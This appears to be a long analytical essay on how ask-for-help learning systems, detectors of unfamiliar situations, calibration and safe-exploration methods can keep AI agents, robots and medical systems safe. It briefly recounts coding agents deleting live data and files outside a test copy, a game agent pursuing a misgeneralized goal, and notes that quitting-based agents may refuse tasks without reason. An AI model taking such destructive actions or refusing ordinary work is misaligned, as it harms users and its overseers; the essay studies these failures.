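The encoding defence is stronger here than it first looks. Suppose a drug is deadly for people with some rare gene, but no doctor knows this yet. The mentor prescribes it to everyone, so copying the mentor's action from a patient without the gene changes nothing. Local generalization holds, and the deaths result from the mentor's ignorance. The assumption fails only where the mentor would have treated the two patients differently, and doctors have already recorded many of those differences. Hospitals keep databases of known allergies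 and interactions, which a designer could use to place the affected patients far apart in the encoding.

This doesn't address the differences that doctors act on without writing them down, or the number of ways warnings can combine. Twenty independent yes-or-no warnings have about a million combinations, and the learner might need separate precedents for each. A designer could avoid most of this by measuring distance differently for each drug, so that the penicillin entry counts only when the learner proposes penicillin. The theorem uses one distance for all actions, but its algorithm already keeps each action's precedents separate, so the change looks like a modest extension.

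Medical AI has a separate weakness that is easy to confuse with this one. Researchers have caused neural networks to give the wrong diagnosis by making imperceptible changes to chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions. The patient's disease and the right treatment stay the same, so this doesn't violate local generalization. It shows that a tiny change in the image can sharply change a network's output. If such a network serves only as the default algorithm, its errors count as ordinary mistakes, and a sound safety check still limits the harm. If the hospital also uses the network to measure the distance between cases, the same tiny change could make a dangerous case look familiar, and the limit would no longer hold.

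### Test databases and live ones

Software has the sharpest boundaries of the three domains. Clearing a test database is routine, but running the same command on the live database can destroy a business. Suppose an agent's state description is 50,000 characters long and the two situations differ only in ten characters of a server's name. If distance is the share of characters that differ, the states are 0.0002 apart and L has to be at least 5,000.

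A one-character error in a command can greatly change what it does. On many systems, "rm *.log" deletes the log files in a folder, while "rm * .log", with one extra space, deletes every file in it. These are different actions taken in the same state. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues keeps them separate because it accepts a precedent only if the mentor chose exactly the same action, and its theory doesn't define closeness between actions. But every distinct command then counts as a separate action with its own queries, and the number of possible commands is practically unlimited. If a designer groups similar commands to reduce the number of queries, the two versions of "rm" may end up in the same group.

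A software company has an advantage over a hospital because it decides which systems are live. It can add a clear label to the agent's state and count a difference in that label as distance 1. But the label has to describe what the command will reach. In both the PocketOS case and the Windows folder link case, a "test" label on the task would have been accurate and would have made the destructive command look familiar.

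Agents can also miss a small, visible change. Plaut describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to collect the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, but it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall as before. The mistake was harmless, though the agent had repeated an old action in a situation that differed only in the coin's position.

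Developers can test for this with pairs of tasks that are identical except for one decisive fact. For example, the agent should delete the data if a backup exists and stop to ask if it doesn't. Developers should count a pair as passed only if the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always deletes or always stops would get half of the tasks right but pass no pairs.

A company can also make the wrong action less harmful without changing the encoding. Suppose it delays every deletion by 48 hours, as Railway now does, and people catch 99% of wrong deletions in that time. Borrowing the delete command from the test database then carries a 1% risk of permanent loss instead of certain loss, and the L it requires falls from 5,000 to 50. A delay won't work for an agent's messages to customers if they have to go out at once.

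## Can the system tell when a situation is new?

Even where similar situations call for similar actions, a learner has to recognize which situations are similar. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm acts alone only within a distance ε of a relevant precedent, and the proof assumes that the algorithm measures this distance perfectly. No real system does, so it matters how much measurement errors weaken the guarantee.

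### Missed novelties and false alarms

A detector can miss a new situation, and the learner then acts alone in an unfamiliar state. It can also raise a false alarm, and the learner then asks about a state it already knows.

Small errors in measuring distance do limited damage. If the learner never reads a distance as less than half its true value, it acts alone only within 2ε of a precedent, and the limit on the harm from each mistake rises from Lε to 2Lε. If it reads distances as up to twice their true value, it asks for help more often. The limit on out-of-distribution queries then grows by a factor of about 2ⁿ in n dimensions, which is about 2 in one dimension and about 1,000 in ten.

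Missing an unfamiliar state entirely is far worse. In the one-dimensional example with a million steps, the default algorithm makes at most about 359 mistakes. The proof allows all of them to happen in unfamiliar states, because the mentor's action replaces the learner's there. If the detector misses 1% of unfamiliar states, three or four mistakes could get through on average, and any of them could be fatal. To keep the risk from misses below 1%, the miss rate has to be below about one in 36,000.

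The requirement also gets stricter for longer runs. Over 100 million steps, the limit on mistakes rises to 1,482, so the miss rate has to fall to about one in 148,000. A detector with a fixed miss rate, however low, can't support the theorem's guarantee that the total added risk tends to zero.

False alarms are safe in themselves, because the learner takes the mentor's action. But if the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, a million-step run produces 10,000 unnecessary queries that need an immediate answer, compared with about 2,400 urgent queries in the original example. The number of extra queries grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the total is no longer sublinear. They can also make the mentor less attentive, as approval prompts did in Anthropic's experiment.

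### How good are existing detectors?

Researchers usually test detectors on image classifiers. They train a network on one collection of pictures, test the detector with pictures from other collections mixed in, and calculate the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen new picture as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

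*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) gives results for seven established detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their average scores were between 69% and 91%, and all seven did worse on new pictures that resembled the training data than on very different ones. The detector with the lowest average scored 99% on handwritten digits but only 52% on photographs of places. Good performance on one kind of novelty is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on another.

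A score of 91% falls far short of what the theorem requires. Suppose the strangeness ratings of familiar and new pictures follow bell curves of equal width. If the detector raises false alarms on 1% of familiar pictures, it misses about 65% of new ones. If its designers lower the threshold until it misses only 1% of new ones, it flags about 65% of familiar pictures. To reach a miss rate of one in 36,000, it would have to flag about 98% of familiar pictures, so the learner would ask about almost every picture.

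### The coin that moved

The CoinRun agent that ran past a moved coin is an example of "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the test. The agent could not have learned from its training data whether it was supposed to reach the coin or the wall, so asking for help would have been the right response.

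Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent would ask at the right moment. Their mentor was a second agent, trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere. They ran the first agent on 1,000 of these levels and compared several rules for asking:

- Five rules used the agent's confidence in its next action. One of them, for example, asked whenever the probability of the most likely action fell below a threshold.
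- Two rules used Deep SVDD, a method that learns what normal data look like and flags anything unusual. One version examined the raw image and the other the agent's internal representation of it.
- A random rule asked with the same fixed probability at every step.

Every rule did better than never asking. But the random rule clearly beat all five confidence rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The agents that used confidence rarely asked when they came across the misplaced coin, and mostly asked at the far wall, after they had passed the coin. The random rule spread its requests over the whole level, so the mentor could often steer the agent toward the coin in time.

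Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers directly on the levels with moved coins to find out how well an asking rule could do. Nobody could do this for an unforeseen situation, but it helped locate the problem. The controller that saw the full image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The controller that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was in view and 13.4% of the time when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many coins happened to be.

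This suggests that the agent's internal representation left out the coin. During training, the agent could collect every coin by running to the wall, so it didn't need to track the coin separately. If so, no detector that relies on that representation can pick up the change in the coin's position. The raw image does include the coin, but a detector that uses it has a different problem, because the coin takes up only a few pixels and the harmless differences between backgrounds are much larger.

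### Why asking at random worked

Plaut describes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The baseline chose at random, at the start of each level, whether the mentor would play it. Deep SVDD did no better than this baseline, and neither did an ensemble, which compares several networks and treats disagreement as a warning. The two best rules were simpler. One asked when the agent's confidence in its action was low, and the other chose at random at each step whether to ask.

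The low-confidence rule probably did better than in the earlier study because the agent could now ask for help late and still succeed. An agent that asks at the wall has lost only time, because a mentor with full control can go back for the coin.

Random asking benefits from the same feature of the game. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of asking for help at each step. If it finds the coin after 100 steps, there is a 10% chance that it has asked. If it misses the coin and stays at the wall until the level times out after 1,000 steps, the chance is 63%. Most of the help therefore goes to levels where the agent is stuck, even though the rule doesn't detect anything.

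This works only because reaching the wall is harmless. If the wall killed the agent after 100 steps, the chance of asking in time would be 10%, the same as on a level where the agent was about to succeed. Raising that chance to 99% would require a probability of asking of about 4.5% per step, and the mentor would then also take control on 99% of the levels that the agent could have finished alone in 100 steps. A coding agent that is about to delete a live database with its third command has even fewer steps in which to ask. Plaut suggests testing asking rules on a version of CoinRun in which the wrong goal is deadly.

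### Training on more varied situations

Designers can sometimes prevent this failure instead of detecting it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the moved coin without any reward on the new levels. But that agent kept learning on those levels, which is an option only if early mistakes are tolerable.

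*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can fail. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the right and wrong goals call for different behavior in only one training level in 1,000. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so training may stop before it corrects the error. In the paper's proposed method, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the coin would then face more and more levels where the coin has been moved. The paper proves that an ideal version of this method prevents the failure. In its experiments, practical versions reduced the failure but didn't always eliminate it.

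The method needs a simulator that can produce the decisive situations and a reward that is correct in them. A company can use it for dangers that its simulator covers, but still needs a detector for the others, which are the hardest for designers to test.

### Does a language model know when it is wrong?

Outsiders can't easily measure how far a new task is from a language model's training data, because the data are usually secret and too vast to search. Researchers often use the model's confidence as a substitute. But a model can be confident in an unfamiliar situation, as the CoinRun agent was when it ran past the coin.

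In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five collections. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, then checked whether these probabilities were calibrated and whether they predicted correctness. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right. Its probabilities predict correctness if right answers tend to get higher ones than wrong answers. A model that always gave right answers a probability of 0.9 and wrong answers 0.8 would be badly calibrated, but its probabilities would separate the two perfectly.

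Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But their probabilities still helped predict which answers were correct, more so in the more accurate models. The AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones ranged from 52% for the weakest model, Falcon 7B, to 86% for the strongest, GPT-4 Turbo. According to Plaut, models are well calibrated before companies fine-tune them for chat, so fine-tuning seems to distort the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

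The difference between the two properties matters for safety. If a calibrated model answers only when its probability is above 99%, at most 1% of those answers will be wrong. If a model merely predicts correctness, someone has to choose the threshold using questions with known answers. Twenty such questions were enough to improve scores on a test that penalized wrong answers but let the models abstain. But a threshold chosen on familiar questions may not suit unfamiliar ones. Conformal prediction, which attaches a formal guarantee to such thresholds, has a similar weakness.

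These models are now old, but the problem with confidence persists. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. This is roughly like being less sure that a patient has an infection than that the patient has bacterial pneumonia. Common methods for improving calibration did not remove these contradictions.

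### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that most tests encourage guessing because they don't penalize wrong answers. Its own test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, penalizes them. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines.

The rate varies widely among leading models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard lists Carbon at 4% at medium effort, so the effort setting a customer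 chooses may matter as well as the model.

Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. The first has a rate of 59%, so it answers 59% of the remaining questions wrongly, which is about 15% of all questions, and declines the other 10%. The second has a rate of 4%, so it answers 1% of all questions wrongly and declines 24%. If each refusal became a query, the second model would send its mentor more than twice as many queries as the first but make about a fifteenth as many errors.

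The rate has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. It also concerns factual questions that the model is given, whereas an agent has to think of questions itself, such as where a folder link leads. Nobody had asked Claude Code that question when it deleted files outside a test copy because of such a link.

### Agents that can quit

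In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can recognize risky tasks and stop. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Another language model simulated the tools, so no action had real effects. Each model did every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

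A language model then scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. On average, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mentioning the option without detailed instructions raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The table shows the results of the detailed instructions for five of the models.

| Model | Tasks it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
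|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models gained much less in safety, and their helpfulness rose by about 0.04. A loss of 0.10 is still modest for the improvement in safety, but it is three times the overall average.

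Noticing a problem is not enough if the agent goes ahead anyway. In one example, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. When the instructions simply mention quitting, the agent recognizes the ambiguity and still sends the money to the first address. With the detailed instructions, it stops and asks which address is right, because the transfer is irreversible. The agent was equally able to detect the problem in both cases, and only the instructions about what to do next differed.

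The study can't show how often these agents would quit without good reason. Every task left out important information, and the simulator was set up to make failure more likely, so there were no ordinary tasks on which quitting would be a mistake. An agent that quit every task would get a perfect safety score. Plaut, who supervised the study, also acknowledges that it lacked a control with instructions that urged safety without mentioning quitting. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the general reminder to be careful. Adding that control and some safe, fully specified tasks would take little extra work and make the result much more useful to anyone deploying an agent.

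### Hospitals the system has never seen

A medical system can encounter an unfamiliar situation when it is used at a different hospital. As Plaut notes, Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A network could also identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. The images therefore contained signs of an unfamiliar source, but a system that reports only the probability of pneumonia cannot flag them.

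A widely used American system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, failed in a similar way. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against their own patients' records and found that it had missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases, despite raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. It was much less accurate than its developer had reported. Nothing in the alerts indicated these errors, and the researchers discovered them only by comparing the alerts with what had happened to the patients.

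Such a shift is easier to detect across a group of patients than in one. Suppose a new scanner raises every image's strangeness rating by half a standard deviation. For a single scan, that gives an AUROC of only about 64%. But the average rating of 100 scans would be five standard errors above normal, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A hospital could detect a new scanner within a day or two, but the system would already have read those 100 scans by then. Averaging also doesn't help detect a single patient with a rare condition.

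Systems that pass difficult cases to doctors can work well in practice, but they don't necessarily detect novelty. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the first results, from more than 80,000 women, this approach needed 44% fewer readings than having two radiologists read every scan, and it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.1.

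However, the software flagged scans for extra review when it estimated a high risk of cancer, not when a scan was unfamiliar. It could have given a low score to an unusual tumour that it had never learned to recognize. The remaining protection was a radiologist, who still read every scan. The trial is good evidence for sharing work between software and doctors, but it doesn't show that software can safely decide which scans no doctor needs to see.

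### What makes a car ask

Some robotaxi requests, such as Waymo's questions about dark traffic signals during the San Francisco blackout, come from rules engineers wrote in advance. The car in Austin also asked a sensible question about the school bus, although it received the wrong answer. These cases show that cars can ask about problems their designers anticipated, but they reveal little about how cars handle unanticipated ones.

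A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what can happen when a car's software doesn't detect that its classifications are unreliable. An Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Plaut cites the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the car's inability to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk was partly to blame. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier path each time the classification changed.

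That switching could have served as a warning. If the car had slowed down and alerted its safety driver when the classification kept changing, it would have had several seconds to spare. Instead, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. The worry was reasonable, since distant objects are often hard to classify and a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. But a false alarm does much less harm if the car only slows gently, so a company can accept far more false alarms if the first response is mild.

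Request logs can't show how often a car fails to notice that a situation is new, because the car makes no request when that happens. Companies could look for these failures by having people review random stretches of driving in which the car made no request. As with tests of mentors, 3,000 stretches without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. Companies would therefore also have to stage unusual scenes on a test track or in a simulator, though these would cover only the kinds of novelty that someone had thought of.

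## Guarantees that rely on a known safe start or calibration data

The ask-for-help theorems assume the learner starts with no knowledge, so their guarantees depend entirely on it recognizing unfamiliar situations and getting good answers about them. Other guarantees start from something people have already checked, such as a controller setting that works or a set of past cases with known answers. These require less help from a mentor while the system runs, but more work from whoever prepares it.

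### Exploring outward from a safe setting

Engineers often have to tune a machine in as few trials as possible. Bayesian optimization does this by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every setting, the model predicts the machine's performance and gives a standard deviation, which is small near settings the engineers have tried and large far from those settings.

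SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, adds a safety rule. The user supplies a threshold below which performance is unsafe and at least one setting whose performance is known to be above it. The user also supplies L, a limit on how fast performance can change with the setting, much as L limits risk in local generalization.

Suppose an engineer is tuning a drone's gain, which sets how strongly the drone corrects its errors. Performance must stay above 0.3, and L is 2 per unit of gain. One step then goes as follows:

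1. The engineer knows that a gain of 1.0 is safe. After a trial there, the model predicts a performance of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05.
2. The algorithm subtracts β standard deviations to get a lower bound. With β set to 2, the bound is 0.7.
3. Even at the steepest possible rate, performance can't fall from 0.7 to 0.3 within a distance of 0.2. The algorithm therefore treats gains from 0.8 to 1.2 as safe.
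4. Within that range, it considers the settings that might be best or might extend the range, and tries the most uncertain one. Suppose that is 1.2.
5. If the new lower bound at 1.2 is 0.8, the safe range now reaches 1.45.

The algorithm uses no mentor, but it has to observe the result of every trial, whereas the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues never observes results. It also needs the value of L. Each trial has to start afresh, so that performance depends on the setting and not on the previous trial.

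Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to tune a controller this way, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt started with a safe but poor controller for a real four-rotor drone and improved it without human intervention. The method is still fairly rare. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization to tune real hardware, and only 16 of them used safe exploration. None of the 17 medical papers did, although many tuned prostheses or exoskeletons while a person was wearing the device.

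### The norm that nobody knows

The whole argument depends on β. If β is too small, the true performance may lie below the "lower bound", and the algorithm may try a dangerous setting. The theory sets β to a noise term plus an upper bound on the function's reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, which measures how much the function varies over its whole range.

An engineer may have some idea of how steep a function can be, but the norm is much harder to guess. A function with 100 separate, identical bumps is no steeper than a function with one, yet its norm is about ten times as large. The engineer would have to know about every bump, including those in the unsafe region that nobody is allowed to explore. Measurements alone give only a lower bound on the norm, because the function may always have more bumps between the measured points.

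Researchers usually fix β at a constant such as 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues say that this often invalidates the guarantee, though it may still produce cautious behaviour. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for their drone, so the theorem does not cover its safe performance, which is evidence about that drone only. Researchers tuning an autonomous racing car reported that wrong settings for the Gaussian process caused safety violations.

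In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. They counted a run as unsafe if any trial fell below the threshold.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function |
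|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LoSBO (the proposed repair) | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem holds when its assumption is true, but even the correct norm can severely limit exploration. In the drone example, a norm of 10 would make β greater than 10. The lower bound at the starting gain would then fall below 0.3, and the algorithm couldn't certify any other gain as safe. Choosing a very high norm as a precaution therefore isn't a solution, and nobody can know how high is high enough for a function they haven't seen.

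### A repair and the replies to it

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting looks most useful. The safety check uses the raw measurement, a limit E on the measurement error, and L. If the drone scores 0.8 and E is 0.05, its performance is at least 0.75. Every gain within 0.225 of the tested one is then certain to be safe, provided E and L are correct.

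The zeros in LoSBO's row therefore follow from the proof. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the artificial functions and added 10%, so the experiment shows that LoSBO explores well but doesn't test whether an engineer can find L for a real machine. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from trials on the machine would be circular, since those trials would already have to be safe.

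Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, reply that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. In one of their examples, a controller multiplies an error by some factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9999, an error of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps, but with a factor of 1.0001 it grows to about 22,000. Near the edge of stability, a tiny change in the setting can change the result enormously, so both L and the norm are huge.

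They estimate the norm during the run instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, and chooses a value that exceeds the norms of more than 90% of them. It underestimated the true norm for 2 of 200 artificial functions. On a real pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, it improved the controller in 30 trials, all of them safe.

The proof assumes that the real function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the generated functions' norms, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge amounts to a prior belief about nature. Even if the assumption is true, the settings in their experiments guarantee only about an 89% probability of a safe run, which may be enough for a pendulum but not for a car with passengers.

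Researchers from both sides have since worked together on the problem. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) write that no general solution exists yet. They measure a function at more and more points, track the rising lower bound on its norm, and extrapolate to the value the bound is approaching. This method has a firmer theoretical basis than earlier estimates, but it needs safe and noise-free measurements, so it suits functions that a computer can calculate rather than physical systems such as a drone that might crash.

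Newer algorithms still rely on prior knowledge of what is safe. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) requires a set of settings known to be safe, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a safe start and a known bound on the norm. According to the second paper, nobody can certify any policy as safe for an unknown system without some structural assumption about that system.

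### A safe policy with room to spare

SafeOpt keeps one setting for a whole trial, whereas constrained Markov decision processes cover learners that choose an action at every step. Each action has a safety cost as well as a reward, and the learner has to keep its expected cost within a budget. Plaut and colleagues point to two results, by Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024), in which the learner satisfies safety constraints that it doesn't know at the start. Both assume that the learner begins with a strictly safe policy, is periodically reset, and observes its safety costs.

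A "strictly" safe policy costs less than the budget, and the learner needs that slack to explore. Suppose the budget is 0.10 per episode, the safe policy costs 0.04, and an untried policy could cost as much as 1. The learner can use the untried policy in a randomly chosen 6.25% of episodes and keep its expected cost at or below 0.10. If the safe policy already cost 0.10, the learner could not try any policy that might cost more.

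A learner can rarely experiment when failures are catastrophic. If a cost of 1 stands for a death, the budget might be one in a million per episode. With a safe policy that carries half that risk, the learner could use a completely unknown policy about once in two million episodes. It can experiment more often only if it has grounds to rule out the worst case, for instance because the new policy differs from the old one in a single manoeuvre. Because the budget limits expected cost, a learner that uses all of it for a million episodes should expect one death.

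Observed costs give little information about the risk of a rare catastrophe, because they are almost always zero. A company could count near misses such as emergency braking instead, but the constraint would then protect people only as well as near misses predict crashes.

Resets are the least realistic of the three assumptions if harm is permanent. A treatment system starts afresh with each new patient, which counts as a reset mathematically, but this doesn't undo harm to the previous patient.

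Assuming a known safe policy is also more demanding than assuming a competent mentor in one respect, because the policy must already specify an action for every state it could reach, while a mentor has to answer only the questions that come up. The fallback in Liaw and Plaut's abstention theorem is a simple policy of this kind.

### Calibrating when to ask

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to determine when a model is too uncertain to act alone. It needs no safe policy and makes no assumption about how gradually risks change.

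Suppose designers collect 99 tasks, score each one as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, and use the 90th smallest score as their limit. If a new task is exchangeable with these, meaning that all 100 tasks were equally likely to arrive in any order, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore falls within the limit with a probability of at least 90%. If the limit is 0.8, a robot that keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2 will keep the right one at least 90% of the time.

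With N past tasks and a permitted error rate of ε, the limit is the score with rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated or even sensible, but a poor model leaves more options on the list.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a rule for when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several possible next steps, and the robot keeps those above the confidence limit. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. For example, if a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which bowl the user means.

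They tested the rule on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, and on a robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps.

| | Kitchen robot | Sorting arm |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 85% | 75% |
| Chose the right plan | 87% | 76% |
| Completed the task | 76% | 74% |
| Asked for help | 67% of tasks | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |
| Chose the right plan without help | 62% | 41% |

Both robots met their targets for choosing a plan. The kitchen robot still failed at some tasks after choosing the right plan because it dropped things, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and that the person answers faithfully. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, whose confidence was badly skewed toward certain answer letters, the plans were right just as often, but the help rate rose from 67% to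 86%.

These robots asked for help on most tasks, and the method does not make them ask less often as they gain experience. At a success rate of 85%, a robot may also fail at 150 of every 1,000 tasks, so the permitted failures accumulate. With their theorem, Plaut and colleagues aim for a total risk that falls toward zero.

Designers can demand a lower error rate, but they need more data to support it. A rate of one in a million takes about a million labelled tasks. With fewer, no score is strict enough to use as the limit, so the robot has to keep every option. Ren and colleagues needed 1.5 hours to label 400 single-step tasks. At that pace, a million would take 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person, which a large company could afford. The harder problem is that the target is an average. If one task in a million is deadly, a robot could get every deadly task wrong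 and still meet the target.

### When the new cases are different

A robot's actions break exchangeability. What it does at one step determines what it sees at the next, so later steps aren't random draws from the calibration data. Ren and colleagues deal with this by treating a whole task as one case. They score the task by the step at which the model had the least confidence in the right action, and a limit loose enough for that step is loose enough for all the others. The calibration tasks contain only correct earlier steps, which is sufficient because a robot that has left out the right action at any step has already failed the task.

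This works within a task but not between tasks, because if the robot breaks the plastic bowls today, more of tomorrow's requests will involve metal ones.

A change in the environment has the same effect, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the change grows. Suppose the total variation distance between the old tasks and the new ones is 0.05. The probability of any event can then rise or fall by at most five percentage points, so a guaranteed success rate of 85% falls to 80% at worst. But if the guarantee limits catastrophic failures to one in a million, the same shift can raise their rate to as much as about one in 20.

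Statisticians have two main remedies, one of which is to reweight the calibration data. If designers know how much more common each kind of case has become, they can give those cases more weight. This helps when a hospital starts to see more elderly patients, but not when a disease is new, because the calibration data has no cases of it to weight.

The other remedy adjusts the limit during use. After each failure the system becomes much more cautious, and after each success slightly less so. If a failure moves the limit nine times as far as a success, the long-run failure rate settles at 10%, whatever the environment does. But the system has to find out each time whether it was right, and it becomes more cautious only after it has failed. That is acceptable for a robot that sometimes fetches the wrong drink, but when failures are fatal, the system is back to learning safety by trial and error.

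### Who already has a safe start?

Controller tuning fits these assumptions best. The machine usually has a setting that works, engineers can restart a trial, sensors measure the result within seconds, and physics gives some idea of how sharply performance can change. According to Stenger and colleagues, researchers have already used the Lipschitz-only method to tune a car's steering controller. The starting setting is known to be safe only in the conditions where it was tested, so a gain that suits an empty drone may not suit one with a heavy parcel. In one project, a drone's tuning algorithm detected slower changes in conditions and adapted to them.

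The previous software release is the natural choice of safe starting point for a whole driving system, but it is hard to show that a release is strictly safe. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need about 75 weeks without a death to show that the rate is below one per 100 million miles. A company that updates its software more often than that can't complete this test for any release, so it has to argue that the new release is similar enough to the old ones for their records to count.

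Treatment protocols are backed by good evidence, but it is mostly about average results among the patients in a trial. The trial may have excluded pregnant women or people with failing kidneys, and the protocol isn't a known safe policy for patients it excluded.

Early drug trials already explore outward from a safe start, since doctors begin with a low dose and raise it only after earlier patients have tolerated it. But side effects may appear late. If one takes six weeks to develop and doctors raise the dose every two weeks, they will have raised it three more times before they see the effect. Electrical stimulation of the brain suits this approach better when its effects appear quickly and doctors can turn the current down. Fiedler and colleagues mention it as an existing use of SafeOpt.

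Software companies often have a tested version and a way to return to it. Many send perhaps 1% of their users to a new version first and withdraw it if errors increase, which is close to the mixture of safe and untried policies in the example above. This catches crashes within minutes, but a version that silently corrupts one record in 10,000 goes unnoticed until someone reads a corrupted record.

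Coding agents fit these assumptions less well, because behaviour that was safe may become dangerous once the agent has new permissions or a tool has changed. SafeOpt could tune a numerical setting such as a memory limit, but L doesn't apply to a choice between two commands. Conformal prediction can handle such choices, and a company could calibrate on whole tasks, as Ren and colleagues did. But the agent's edits change the codebase that its next task starts from, and an attacker who plants instructions in a file chooses them deliberately, not at random. The calibration data would have to come from attacks as good as the ones the agent will face.
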